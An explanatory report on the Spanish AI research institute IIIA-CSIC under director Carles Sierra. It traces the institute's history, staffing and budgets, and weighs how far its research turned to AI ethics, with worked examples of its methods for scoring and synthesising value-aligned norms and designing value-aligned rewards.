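# Carles Sierra as director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) and the institute's work on AI ethics

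## The institute, its director and the ideas they started from

The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA, from its name in Spanish and Catalan) is a public research centre in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. It is part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), a state agency with institutes in almost every field. Carles Sierra, a computer scientist who works on systems of interacting programs, has directed the IIIA since 2019. Under Sierra, ethics and human values have become a visible part of the institute's research. But people at the institute were already writing rules for artificial agents in the 1990s, and it is hard to tell what changed after 2019 without knowing about that earlier work.

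CSIC was founded in 1939. According to CSIC's *History*, it took over the duties and premises of a scientific research committee founded in 1907, whose first president was the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. CSIC now has more than 17,000 professionals and 120 centres, according to its *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial CSIC 2025-2030* (CSIC, 2026). The institute has fewer than a hundred full-time staff.

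### From Blanes to Bellaterra

The institute grew out of a group that began work in 1985 in Blanes, a seaside town about 70 kilometres north of Barcelona. Enric Trillas, then president of CSIC and a pioneer of fuzzy logic in Spain, had asked Ramon López de Mántaras to start an AI department at CSIC's new Centre for Advanced Studies there. According to Sierra's *Message from the Director*, in 1994 the group became an institute and moved to the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where it remains.

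López de Mántaras founded the institute and served as its director, according to *Ramon López de Mántaras*, a profile from CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. He was still director on 14 December 2018, when Mondragon Unibertsitatea published *Ramón Lopez de Mantaras, former student of Mondragon Goi Eskola Politeknikoa*, a notice of his National Research Award. *Ramón López de Mántaras*, an undated profile from Fundación Bankinter, lists him as deputy director, so somebody else probably headed the institute for part of its first 25 years.

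Sierra became director in 2019, according to *Carles Sierra*, a profile by the Catalan education foundation Fundació Bofill. The published profiles don't describe how CSIC chose him. He still holds the post, and CSIC lists him as the institute's director among the contributors to its 2026 strategy.

CSIC appointed Sierra from within the institute. He took a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Catalonia in 1989. According to *Carles Sierra*, an entry in the business directory The Org, he moved to the institute in 1994, the year it opened, and became a full professor in 2003. By 2019 he had been there for 25 years, and the research he was known for was already a large part of the institute's work.

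### Agents, norms and values

That research uses the terms *agent* and *multi-agent system*. Suppose the residents of a block of flats share one charging point for electric cars, and each resident has an app that books charging time. Each app is an agent because it chooses its own actions, such as which slot to ask for and whether to swap it. Robots and people can be agents too. The apps and the residents together form a multi-agent system because several agents interact and each has its own aim, in this case a full battery by morning.

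Left to themselves, the fastest apps would take the best hours every night, so the residents agree on a *norm*, a rule about what agents must, may or must not do and what happens if they break it. No car may stay plugged in for more than three hours, and anyone who overstays loses the next booking. The residents chose this norm because they care about equality, which is a *value*, something people consider important and use to judge actions and rules. A clock can show whether a car has broken the norm, but it is harder to judge whether the norm serves equality, and a nurse who works nights might say it doesn't.

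Sierra's early work dealt with agents that bargain. He was a visiting researcher at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London in 1996 and 1997, according to TU Wien's profile *Carles Sierra*. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, a much-cited model of automated negotiation. An agent scores each offer on several issues, such as price and delivery date, weights the scores by how much each issue matters to it, and adds them up. If the total is too low, it makes a counter-offer. How much it concedes depends on the time left before its deadline, how scarce its resources have become and how the other side has behaved. At eight in the evening, a charging app built this way might hold out for the best slot, but by midnight it might settle for a worse one. Each agent seeks a good deal for itself, and nothing in the model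 measures whether the deal is fair.

*Electronic institutions*, which TU Wien also lists among Sierra's contributions, introduce norms. They are software environments where agents can deal with each other only on fixed terms. The standard example is an online auction. The designers first define the roles of buyer, seller and auctioneer. They then split the process into stages such as registration, bidding and payment, and specify who may send which message at each stage and what has to happen before anyone can move on. Once the auction is running, every message goes through the software, which accepts a bid only if the sender has registered as a buyer, bidding is open and the sender has enough credit. The winner is obliged to pay and cannot leave until the payment has gone through.

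Some norms in such a system are impossible to break, because the software blocks the forbidden action. Others can be broken, but at a penalty, such as a late payer forfeiting a deposit. In both cases the auction house can admit agents built by strangers without inspecting their code or trusting their intentions, because it controls what they can do once inside.

The institute took this up early. Pablo Noriega, who was still in its multi-agent group in 2024, modelled the fish auctions of Spanish ports in his 1997 doctoral thesis, more than twenty years before Sierra became director. The work has continued, and IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024* lists a chapter by Nardine Osman, Sierra and others on uHelp, an app for finding volunteers for everyday tasks, in a book on applications of electronic institutions. The institute therefore has long experience with norms, but its early work was meant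 to keep trade orderly, and an auction can enforce its rules perfectly even when they are unfair. Judging whether a rule is good requires a way to represent the value behind it, which the early systems lacked.

Sierra and others later grouped negotiation, norms, argumentation and trust under the name *agreement technologies*, methods that help independent agents reach and keep agreements. According to IIIA-CSIC's page on Sierra, this is one of his fields, and he has written more than 400 papers and received the 2019 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, a prize from the main international association of computer scientists. He took over the institute that same year, so the award recognised earlier work. He also edited the field's leading journal, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from 2014 to 2019.

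Neither profile mentions ethics. The one from TU Wien, written while Sierra was president of the European AI association, describes his focus at the time as AI for education and social applications of AI. The one from Fundació Bofill lists distributed intelligent systems and agreement technologies. Such profiles are often out of date, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Sierra's reputation was still based on his work on agents and agreements well into his time as director.

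### Three departments and a transfer unit

The institute has three research departments, and Sierra heads none of them. Jesús Cerquides leads the *learning systems* department, which develops machine-learning methods and applies them, often in medicine. One of its techniques is case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. The department's work in 2024 included a model that helps doctors choose the first hormone dose in fertility treatment, a study of indoor air pollution and a wearable device for recording brain activity.

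*Logic and reasoning*, under Jordi Levy, is the most mathematical of the departments. Its members study fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, and ways to reason from uncertain or contradictory information. They also write algorithms for hard optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes for electric vans.

Sierra is a member of the third department, *multi-agent systems*, which Marco Schorlemmer heads. Its subjects include negotiation, trust and reputation, and the organisation of groups of agents. IIIA-CSIC's list of the department's work for 2024 includes a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, emergency simulations for training Catalan firefighters, and automatic checks of building plans against construction rules. The department also does most of the institute's work on norms and values, though much of its research is unrelated to ethics.

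A separate technology transfer unit takes the institute's results to companies and schools. Its engineers build prototypes and test whether a method works on a client's problem. The unit also sells consultancy, training and time on the institute's computing cluster. It says it prioritizes direct collaboration, followed by spin-off companies. The institute produces little formal intellectual property. In 2024 it registered one trade secret and one piece of software, which plans walking or cycling routes away from polluted air.

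The institute's description of its expertise has changed slightly. In the director's message, which dates from about 2019 because it refers to 25 years of growth since 1994, Sierra lists eight areas, including agreement technologies. IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2023* omits agreement technologies and adds both law and science and technology studies. The message and the reports for 2023 and 2024 all give the same figure of more than 3,000 publications since 1985, although researchers at the institute publish dozens of papers a year.

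### Staff and money

The institute barely grew during most of Sierra's first years as director. It had 76 full-time staff in 2020, 79 in 2021, 76 in 2022 and 79 in 2023. Students, whom the institute counts as staff, numbered 29 in both 2020 and 2023, while research staff went from 36 to 40. In his foreword to the 2023 report, Sierra nonetheless describes "a dynamic growth phase" in research scope and human resources. In 2024 the total rose 23 per cent to 97, and Sierra wrote of a community of more than a hundred members, presumably including visitors or part-time staff.

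IIIA-CSIC also states in its 2024 report that women made up slightly over a third of full-time staff, "nearly doubling their representation compared to previous years". This does not fit the 2023 figure, which was already 32 per cent. Women's share was lowest in research, at 22.5 per cent of posts in 2023, and the institute acknowledges in both reports that this has to change.

IIIA-CSIC reported a total budget of €3.08 million for 2023 and €4.93 million for 2024. The two reports divide the money differently, so the apparent 60 per cent increase is hard to interpret.

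| Budget item | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | €1,579,099 | €1,867,295 |
| Projects and contracts | €1,310,058 | €215,137 |
| Linked to research projects | no such item | €2,848,417 |
| Not itemised | €191,637 | none |
| Total | €3,080,794 | €4,930,848 |

The 2024 report also puts growth at "around 25%" over three years. If that is right, the budget at the start of those three years was about €3.9 million, well above the total reported for 2023. Either the budget fell sharply and then recovered, or the 2023 and 2024 totals measure different things. The second explanation is more likely because the 2024 column has a new category. Permanent staff is the safest comparison, since it has the same label in both years, and it rose by 18 per cent. The institute clearly has more money than it did, but the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of its growth.

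Project sums also need careful reading. The 2024 report lists €12 million for TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI with Sierra as the institute's lead. That sum is the grant for the whole network, in which the institute was one of many partners, and is more than twice the institute's entire budget for the year.

Only partial figures are available for 2025, as the annual report on IIIA-CSIC's home page covers 2024. CSIC (2026), in its yearly figures for each centre, counts 75 staff at the institute in 2025, with 72 publications, seven doctoral theses and 11 projects under the European Union's research framework programmes. The difference from the previous year's 97 staff does not show that the institute shrank, because CSIC and the institute categorise staff differently. CSIC counts only eight researchers in training there, while the institute counted 27 doctoral students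 in 2023.

Sierra is the lead researcher for a laboratory where people will work with robots and other artificial agents. The institute's 2024 report lists its funding as €186,585. In September 2025 Spain's official gazette published a call for tenders valued at €145,002, split into a computing core and a set of robots (BOE, 2025). ABC.AZ (2026), citing the newspaper *El País*, gave the cost as €175,500, which is almost exactly the tender value plus Spain's 21 per cent sales tax, and said the money came from the European Regional Development Fund. Plans for the laboratory include a social robot for the treatment of children with autism, and "ethical responsibility" is one of its declared themes.

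## How much of the research moved to ethics

The institute was involved in a public statement on AI ethics two years before Sierra became its director. On 7 and 8 March 2017, AI researchers and other experts met at CosmoCaixa, a science museum in Barcelona, to debate the risks of AI. Most of them signed a text now known as the Barcelona Declaration. *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, a paper written in 2018 that reprints the text, names Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Ramon López de Mántaras, then the institute's director, as organisers. Steels presented the declaration on the last day. *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, a news item from the co-organiser Biocat, says the assembled experts drafted the declaration and calls Steels and López de Mántaras its promoters. Sierra is not among the organisers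 or speakers named in the 2018 paper.

IIIA-CSIC has claimed a larger role in the declaration over time. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) calls the institute a "co-promoter", which fits the 2018 paper, where it is one of several supporting bodies. *Ethics and AI*, the web page for the institute's ethics research, calls the declaration "IIIA-led", which is true only in the sense that the institute's director was one of the two organisers.

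The signatories made eight points. They distinguished AI built on human knowledge from AI that learns from data, and expected the best results from combining the two. They wanted Europe to invest far more, including in laboratories with permanent funding, and they wanted developers to be honest about what the technology couldn't do. A European agency, or a network of national ones, should test AI systems before widespread use. Anyone affected by an automated decision, such as one on a loan or parole, should get an explanation in plain language and be able to challenge the decision, and a system that doesn't allow this should not go into service. Chatbots should identify themselves as machines. The signatories also wanted clear rules for autonomous systems, with someone held responsible for their failures, and they wanted people to keep learning and practising the skills that AI imitates.

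Most of these demands are for external controls, such as tests, labels, explanations and legal responsibility. The demand for rules that developers can build into autonomous systems is closest to the institute's own research on norms. The signatories did not ask for machines that reason about human values, which the institute now works on.

### The ethics theme and its difficulty

Ethics at the institute is a research theme that cuts across the three departments. Its contact is Nardine Osman, a tenured scientist in the multi-agent systems department. IIIA-CSIC bases the work on three principles:

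- People's needs and values must drive AI systems, and the systems must change as those needs and values change.
- The governance of AI must be democratic, so that people have a say in how their technology behaves.
- Working with machines ethically takes a humanist perspective, which treats AI as one part of a wider human intelligence that arises from people, computers and their surroundings acting on one another.

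In the block of flats with one charging point, the first principle means that the booking rules should change when the residents' priorities do, for example when a district nurse who needs the car at all hours moves in. Under the second, the residents would set the rules themselves instead of accepting the app maker's. The third is harder to turn into a software requirement.

The institute plans to put the first two into practice largely with methods it already had. Residents would argue and negotiate in ordinary language, and language software would translate the outcome into formal norms. Learning programs would detect when a norm no longer served its purpose and suggest a better one, but people would still make the decision.

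But they may decide badly. Suppose the owners in the building outvote the tenants and agree that tenants may charge only after midnight. The procedure was democratic, and the software could enforce the result without error. IIIA-CSIC raises this problem under the headings of both ethics and law, and calls such outcomes "wrongful agreements", meaning agreements that are unethical or illegal. It recommends working with ethicists and lawyers to analyse carefully how what people want relates to what is ethical and what is legal, but it does not propose a procedure.

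An illegal agreement is easier to handle because the law provides a standard from outside the group. If the midnight rule is legal but unfair, either somebody can overrule the vote, which means the residents no longer govern their own system, or the system serves whatever the majority wants. The problem gets harder when software also adapts the rules and punishes violations, which IIIA-CSIC describes as giving a machine "executive and judiciary powers". The second principle therefore needs a limit, and the institute has not yet said who should set it.

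### New disciplines

The clearest change under Sierra is in who works at the institute. In his foreword to the 2020 report, he mentioned neither ethics nor law. By 2024, according to IIIA-CSIC, he was describing research that combined computer science with law, sociology and education.

Núria Vallès-Peris, a sociologist of technology, holds a permanent research post. One of her projects, funded with €31,297 from the charity Ayuda en Acción, examined generative AI in Spanish vocational education. It found that teachers and students widely used tools such as ChatGPT, especially on the higher-level courses, but without a clear teaching strategy or materials made for vocational training. It made ten recommendations on matters such as equity and the role of teachers. She has also co-written work on designing an app together with people with autism. She studies how people live with the technology,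 which requires interviews and fieldwork more than algorithms.

Pompeu Casanovas, a legal scholar, is a research professor in the same department. He leads a €60,000 Catalan grant for the Institute of Law and Technology at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, covering data protection, ethical monitoring and automated checks of legal compliance. On 26 June 2023 that group became an associated unit of IIIA-CSIC, a status that ties a university group to a CSIC centre. According to IIIA-CSIC, the lawyers are to share ethical and legal knowledge with its researchers, develop joint projects with them and set up a "Legal Knowledge Hub". Antoni Roig, a constitutional lawyer from the same group, had already opened one of the discussions at the 2017 meeting in Barcelona.

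The newcomers were still active in May 2026, when Vallès-Peris and Casanovas took part with Margarida Romero in a seminar that IIIA-CSIC announced as "Digital Humanism at the IIIA".

Sierra's human–AI interaction laboratory is a less certain sign of a turn to ethics. Its stated goal is to develop agents that can perceive, reason and act in rich social settings, but a social skill such as queuing doesn't make a robot ethical. IIIA-CSIC's 2026 trainee offers include a job building machine-learning infrastructure for a "newly established" SocialMinds AI laboratory, which is probably the same one.

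### Counting the projects

IIIA-CSIC's 2024 report lists 28 research projects and briefly describes almost all of them. A narrow count of ethics projects includes only those whose descriptions give ethics, human values or trust, either in AI or between people online, as a main aim. A wider count adds projects whose descriptions include values, equity, ethical monitoring or responsible use as part of the work. Both counts exclude projects that treat privacy or explanation purely as technical goals, as well as the project on building regulations, whose "norms" are construction codes.

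| Department | Projects, 2024 | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | 8 | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| Logic and reasoning | 7 | 0 | 1 (14%) |
| Multi-agent systems | 13 | 5 (38%) | 8 (62%) |
| Total | 28 | 7 (25%) | 11 (39%) |

On the narrow count, a quarter of the projects are about ethics, values or trust, and most of those are in one department. The figure for learning systems is less reliable than it looks. One of its two projects is Desafia2030, which produces a course and teaching materials on AI ethics and which IIIA-CSIC had listed under multi-agent systems a year earlier. The other is HumanE-AI-Net, a European network for "human-centric" AI. IIIA-CSIC says it used money from that network and another project to study statistical models for crowdsourcing and citizen science. The network's aims are ethical, but the institute spent at least some of its share on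 ordinary machine learning.

The seven projects on the narrow count also differ in kind. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and TELSEC4TAI are networks of research groups, the last with a budget of only €13,500. Desafia2030 is mainly about training. iTRUST studies how hate speech and false news erode trust on social media, and develops tools to counter them. The other two, VALAWAI and Value-Awareness Engineering (VAE), both began in 2022 and have human values as their central subject. VALAWAI is a European project under Sierra, and VAE is a Spanish one under Osman. VAE is based on the idea that values guide human morality, so AI systems should also reason about values, act in line with them and explain their behaviour in moral terms.

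Funding would be a better measure than the number of projects, but the published sums aren't suitable for this comparison. The totals listed for the seven projects add up to about €30 million, six times the institute's budget for 2024. TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net account for €24 million of that, but both are listed with the grant for the whole network. VAE is listed at €1,967,650, more than the institute spent on all its permanent staff in 2024. Its reference code in the 2023 report marks it as one part of a coordinated project, so the sum may include money for partners elsewhere. It could also be an error, since most of the same ministry's other grants to the institute are between about €36,000 and €208,000. In either case, the sum can't be taken as the institute's own funding for ethics.

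### Compared with 2020

The 2020 report is the closest thing to a baseline, although Sierra had already been director for about a year. It describes only the 15 projects that started in 2020, so its list cannot be compared with the 28 projects running in 2024. Comparing projects by the start dates in the two later reports is fairer.

| Projects that started in | Total | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
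| 2020 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2022 to 2024 | 23 | 5 (22%) |

The increase is small, and so is the number of projects. One more ethics project in 2020 would have brought that year's share to 20 per cent. The content changed more than the share did. Both 2020 ethics projects were large European networks on trustworthy AI, whereas the later group includes the two projects about values.

The number of projects that meet the narrow criterion did not rise between 2023 and 2024 either. IIIA-CSIC listed 37 projects in 2023, and six of them meet it. The seventh, TELSEC4TAI, began in 2023 but is missing from that year's list, so all seven were already running that year. Their share rose in 2024 because many other projects ended, and none of the three that started that year qualifies.

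The share of doctoral theses on ethics shows no trend. Four students defended theses in each of the three years with full lists (2020, 2023 and 2024). In 2020, one of the four theses, a study of water policy, was about values. In 2023 there were two, Manel Rodríguez-Soto's on teaching agents to act in line with values and Athina Georgara's on trustworthy ways to assign people to teams. The other two dealt with traffic control and fertility treatment. In 2024 the only clear case was Nieves Montes's thesis on engineering values into autonomous agents. Under a wider definition, Thiago Freitas dos Santos's thesis on detecting when members of online communities break the rules would also count. The remaining two were on fertility treatment and delivery routes. With only four theses a year, a single thesis changes the share by 25 percentage points.

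### A new direction or an old one renamed

Much of the evidence suggests that the institute was continuing earlier work. In the timeline of its 2020 report, IIIA-CSIC puts the "consolidation" of its research on responsible AI in the same entry as the Barcelona Declaration, so before Sierra became director. In the same report, the institute already describes a team working on value alignment, or getting the behaviour of AI systems to serve human values. It presents alignment as the latest stage of its "long history" with norms, after work on how to write them formally, put them into practice and choose between them.

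The 2020 thesis on water policy is a good example of how the institute's earlier research led to work on ethics. Antonio Perelló Moragues, supervised by the norms specialist Pablo Noriega, started from the idea that making policy means choosing between values. He built simulations in which agents respond to a policy on water use, so that different groups could judge the outcome by their own values. One of his research questions was whether such policies are a convenient test case for value alignment in AI generally. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so he had probably started before Sierra became director.

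The researchers are largely the same too. IIIA-CSIC lists 14 under the ethics theme, of whom ten are in the multi-agent systems department and only one is in logic and reasoning. Several of the ten, including Noriega, Osman and Sierra, had worked on norms, trust or negotiation for years.

Research outside that department changed little. The trainee projects IIIA-CSIC lists for 2026 include faster solvers for logic problems, timetabling with language models, machine learning for epidemiology and defences against attacks on AI systems. Only one of the 11 projects is mainly about ethics, Vallès-Peris's study of how international health organisations approach AI. Two more touch on ethics, one on learning with several objectives and one on a chatbot for art therapy.

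The move to ethics is probably best described as a change of direction within one department that continued earlier work and added new disciplines, rather than just a new name for existing research. Researchers on the values projects have to consider whether a rule is fair, a question that the work on early auction systems never addressed. The sociologists and lawyers also brought methods that the institute's earlier work on norms did not use.

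Sierra has contributed to that change more by leading projects than by writing papers. He leads or co-leads four of the seven projects on the narrow count: TAILOR, VALAWAI, iTRUST and TELSEC4TAI. He also co-supervised Montes's thesis, with Osman, and Georgara's. But he wrote none of the 21 publications from 2021 to 2026 on the ethics theme's page, while Maite López-Sánchez, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar or both co-wrote 12 of them. The page is not a complete list. IIIA-CSIC's 27 selected publications for the department in 2024 include five with values or ethics in the title. Sierra co-wrote two of these, both about medicine, and López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar co-wrote the other three.

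## How the institute tests whether a rule serves a value

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to calculate how well a norm serves a value, which the early electronic institutions lacked. All five authors worked at the institute. Sierra and colleagues first presented the method at a workshop in 2019. Two of the three grants that funded the work date from 2017, so it probably began before Sierra became director.

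### A score for a norm

The method treats the world as a set of states, such as how much money each person has, and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes which state an action leads to. In the paper's example, a salary payment normally raises a person's money by the full salary, but by only 80 per cent of it under a 20 per cent tax.

A value is a particular person's preference between states, expressed as a number from −1 to 1. The number measures how much better or worse the new state is than the old one, and 0 means no difference. For instance, someone who values equality between women and men prefers a state in which both earn the same.

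A path is a chain of steps, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v*, for a person *α*, is the average preference over every step of every path that is possible under the norm:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\left(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\right)}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

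Here *p* is a path, *d* is a step in it, *p_I[d]* and *p_F[d]* are the states before and after that step, and *Prf* is the preference. A positive score means the norm tends to lead to better states.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share the charging point in their block of flats, and each has had eight hours of charging so far. Every night one of them wins all eight hours. A proposed norm would make the winner leave two hours to the other. Inequality can be measured as the gap between their totals divided by the larger total, and the preference for each step is the fall in that figure. Either neighbour can win each night, so there are four possible paths over two nights.

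| Winners | Hours without the norm (Ana, Ben) | Sum of preferences | Hours with the norm (Ana, Ben) | Sum of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana | 24, 8 | −0.67 | 20, 12 | −0.40 |
| Ana, Ben | 16, 16 | 0 | 16, 16 | 0 |
| Ben, Ana | 16, 16 | 0 | 16, 16 | 0 |
| Ben, Ben | 8, 24 | −0.67 | 12, 20 | −0.40 |

Without the norm, the preferences add up to −1.33 over eight steps (four paths of two nights each), so the alignment is −1.33 divided by eight, or −0.17. With the norm, they add up to −0.80, so the alignment is −0.10. The norm therefore serves equality better than having no norm, by 0.07. Both scores are negative because Ana and Ben start out equal and can only become less equal.

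The example also shows a weakness of scoring change, which is that a norm that keeps two people perfectly equal gets zero, and so does one that keeps them as unequal as they were. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, built on the formula at Oxford and applied it to a self-driving car. A car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety, while one that speeds up whenever the road is safe scores −0.22. The scores rank the cars correctly, but the zero doesn't show how safe the first car is. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, avoided the problem for equality by scoring only the state after each step, using the Gini index, a standard measure of economic inequality.

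The formula also gives every path the same weight. If Ana's app is faster and wins every night, only the first row of the table matters, and the two scores double to −0.33 and −0.20. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real choices are rarely equally likely and leave the problem to later work. In worlds with too many paths to list, they take a random sample.

### Four meanings of equality

Sierra and colleagues tried the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that took 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and scored each norm under four definitions of equality.

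Under the strictest definition, the one in the charging example, the progressive tax came first whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it takes the same share from both players and so leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The two definitions that mixed equality with personal gain usually produced a tie. Under the fourth, which counted only the player's own gain, no tax came first or tied for first. When both players moved at random, all three norms tied under every definition.

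Few people would call the fourth definition equality, but the formula works just as well with it. Somebody has to choose the measure, and in this experiment that choice decided which tax came out best. Combining several people's preferences raises the same problem. Barez and Torr point out that a utilitarian method can give a different answer from an egalitarian one, and that preferences may not simply add up.

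A more basic objection is that the method assumes a value's worth lies in the consequences of acting on it, while some values may not be about outcomes at all. Suppose a landlord secretly reads a tenant's messages and never uses what he learns. The tenant is no poorer or less safe, but most people would say that the landlord has violated her privacy. One reply is to make the record of past actions part of the state, so that a state in which the landlord has read the messages counts as worse. *Machines that now what matters* (Sierra, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a conference in Marbella, includes the history of actions in this way. This handles the landlord case, but it makes the list of states much longer, and someone still has to decide how bad each past action was.

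Researchers at the institute disagree about how much the 2019 method settled. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues describe it as an exception in a field that typically neglects the mathematics of how norms promote values. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno write that nobody has yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, although Osman co-authored the 2019 method. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman and colleagues, including Sierra, criticise earlier work for treating values as labels on actions or states rather than as part of how an agent reasons.

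### Searching for the best rules

Once norms have scores, a computer can search for the norm with the highest score. Programs that write norms already existed. One, IRON, produces rules that prevent conflicts without over-regulating, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) searched for rules that served a value.

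They simulated a society of 200 agents with random amounts of wealth, ten of whom always tried to evade tax. In each round the agents paid a share of their wealth into a common fund, which grew by 5 per cent and then went back to them. Four norms, with 12 adjustable numbers in total, set the tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, each fifth's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

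The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the best ones. Each candidate was a complete set of rules, and its score was the average result of 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each. Unlike the original formula, this version used only the final state of each run.

Montes and Sierra tested two values, equality and fairness. They measured equality with the Gini index, so that a perfectly equal society scored 1. They defined fairness as evaders ending up poor, with a score of 1 if all ten evaders finished in the poorest fifth and −1 if none did. They also searched for a compromise in two ways, first by maximising the product of the two scores and then by maximising whichever score was lower.

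| Rules chosen for | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No change (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rules that were best for equality let most of the evaders become the richest agents in the society. Unexpectedly, the rules that were best for fairness took 72 and 66 per cent of wealth per round from the top two fifths, because evaders who escaped detection rose into those groups. Much of that wealth went to the middle, where most agents were honest. This also made the society more equal, but it left many law-abiding agents poor.

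Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among the members of a team, to see which norms mattered most. Tax collection accounted for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality. For fairness, the way the fund was shared out contributed about as much (0.45) as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42). An official who wanted to punish evasion might easily have overlooked how the fund was shared out.

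The experiment shows that the search works and that it can reveal a conflict between values. It is not a guide to tax policy, and Montes and Sierra don't present it as one. The simulated agents never change their behaviour, so nobody works less or hides money when the rate reaches 72 per cent, and no honest agent starts cheating. The definition of fairness is also open to dispute, since it counts an evader who pays every fine and stays in the middle class as a failure. Changing either assumption could change which rules the search selects.

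Other researchers have extended the approach. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) search for norms that serve several values at once, including the values of groups that disagree.

### Designing the rewards instead

Manel Rodríguez-Soto, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar have developed a separate method, without Sierra, in which the designer shapes the goals an agent learns to pursue. It uses reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. But an agent with a task may get more reward by ignoring everyone else's interests.

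A delivery robot might have a choice of two routes. The short one crosses a playground, earning 10 points for speed but losing one for safety. The detour earns 6 points and loses none. If the designer multiplies the safety penalty by a weight of three, the short route still scores 7 points and the robot takes it. With a weight of five, the short route scores only 5, so the robot takes the detour, as it would with any weight above four. In an earlier version of the method, the designers use the smallest weight that still guarantees the most ethical behaviour, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

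The weights are harder to find when there are several values. Rodríguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, give an algorithm that computes them. It first works out how an agent with the right priorities would behave, then finds weights that make this behaviour the most rewarding. An ordinary learning program can then learn the behaviour from a single combined reward. The researchers tested the method on a simulated self-driving car with three values, safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own goal). The car learned to act in line with all three, and its behaviour changed with how the designers ranked them. In a second, artificial test, the researchers measured how much computation the method needed as the number of values increased.

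The guarantee is mathematical, but it depends on several assumptions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) identifies two: the values must form a complete ranking, and the agent's own goal can never come first. If safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for any loss of safety. If the safety reward counted every small risk, a car that put safety first would stay parked. The rewards must also capture the values correctly, the simulated world must resemble the real one, and the agent must learn the best behaviour it can. If the designers forget to penalise driving close to cyclists, the car can endanger them even though the proof holds.

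Reward design requires control over how the agent learns. The owner of a platform often has no access to the inner workings of the agents that use it, which is partly why Montes and Sierra chose norms instead.

### VALAWAI and the hospital study

VALAWAI, which has a budget of €3.9 million and runs until 2026, is meant to apply these ideas outside the simulator. Its architecture draws on the global neuronal workspace, a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes run in the brain at once and compete for a shared workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them. In a program built this way, one part might draft a reply while another detected that it revealed private information, and the warning would reach every other part before the reply went out. The project combines this architecture with models of moral judgement from psychology.

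The partners apply the approach to social media, social robots and medical protocols, and have made more progress in some areas than in others. As of December 2025, CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's record of the project's output, listed two versions of the software toolbox. For social media, it listed a platform for tracking moral language and several studies of how people share political misinformation. The partners had also run user studies on robots. In one, people who had heard moral stories about robots were more likely to treat robots as having beliefs and intentions. This finding does not show whether a robot can respect a value.

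The medical work is closest to the institute's method. Medical ethics commonly relies on four principles: respect the patient's choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. To score a treatment by these principles, a program needs a measure for each, but medicine has no equivalent of the Gini index for respecting a patient's choices. Rodríguez-Soto, Osman, Sierra and hospital colleagues set out the problem in a 2024 paper, and in 2025 they published the design of a user study to find out what the principles mean in practice.

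This is difficult when, for example, a ventilator might prolong the life of a frail patient with pneumonia, but she once told her doctor that she never wanted one. Ventilation scores well for doing good but badly for respecting her choices, unless she has since changed her mind or was confused when she said it. Two doctors could agree on every fact and still give different scores. A study that asked staff to judge such cases could show which facts affect their scores and how much they disagree, but not whether they were right. Patients might score the same cases differently.

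In December 2025 CORDIS listed the design of this study and a first release of software for managing medical protocols, but no results from the study. CSIC had separately registered a software library for calculating value alignment, dated 12 December 2024, but the registrations in the institute's annual report for that year don't include it.

Related work on firefighters is also at an early stage. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodríguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework for building a fire department's values into simulated emergencies.

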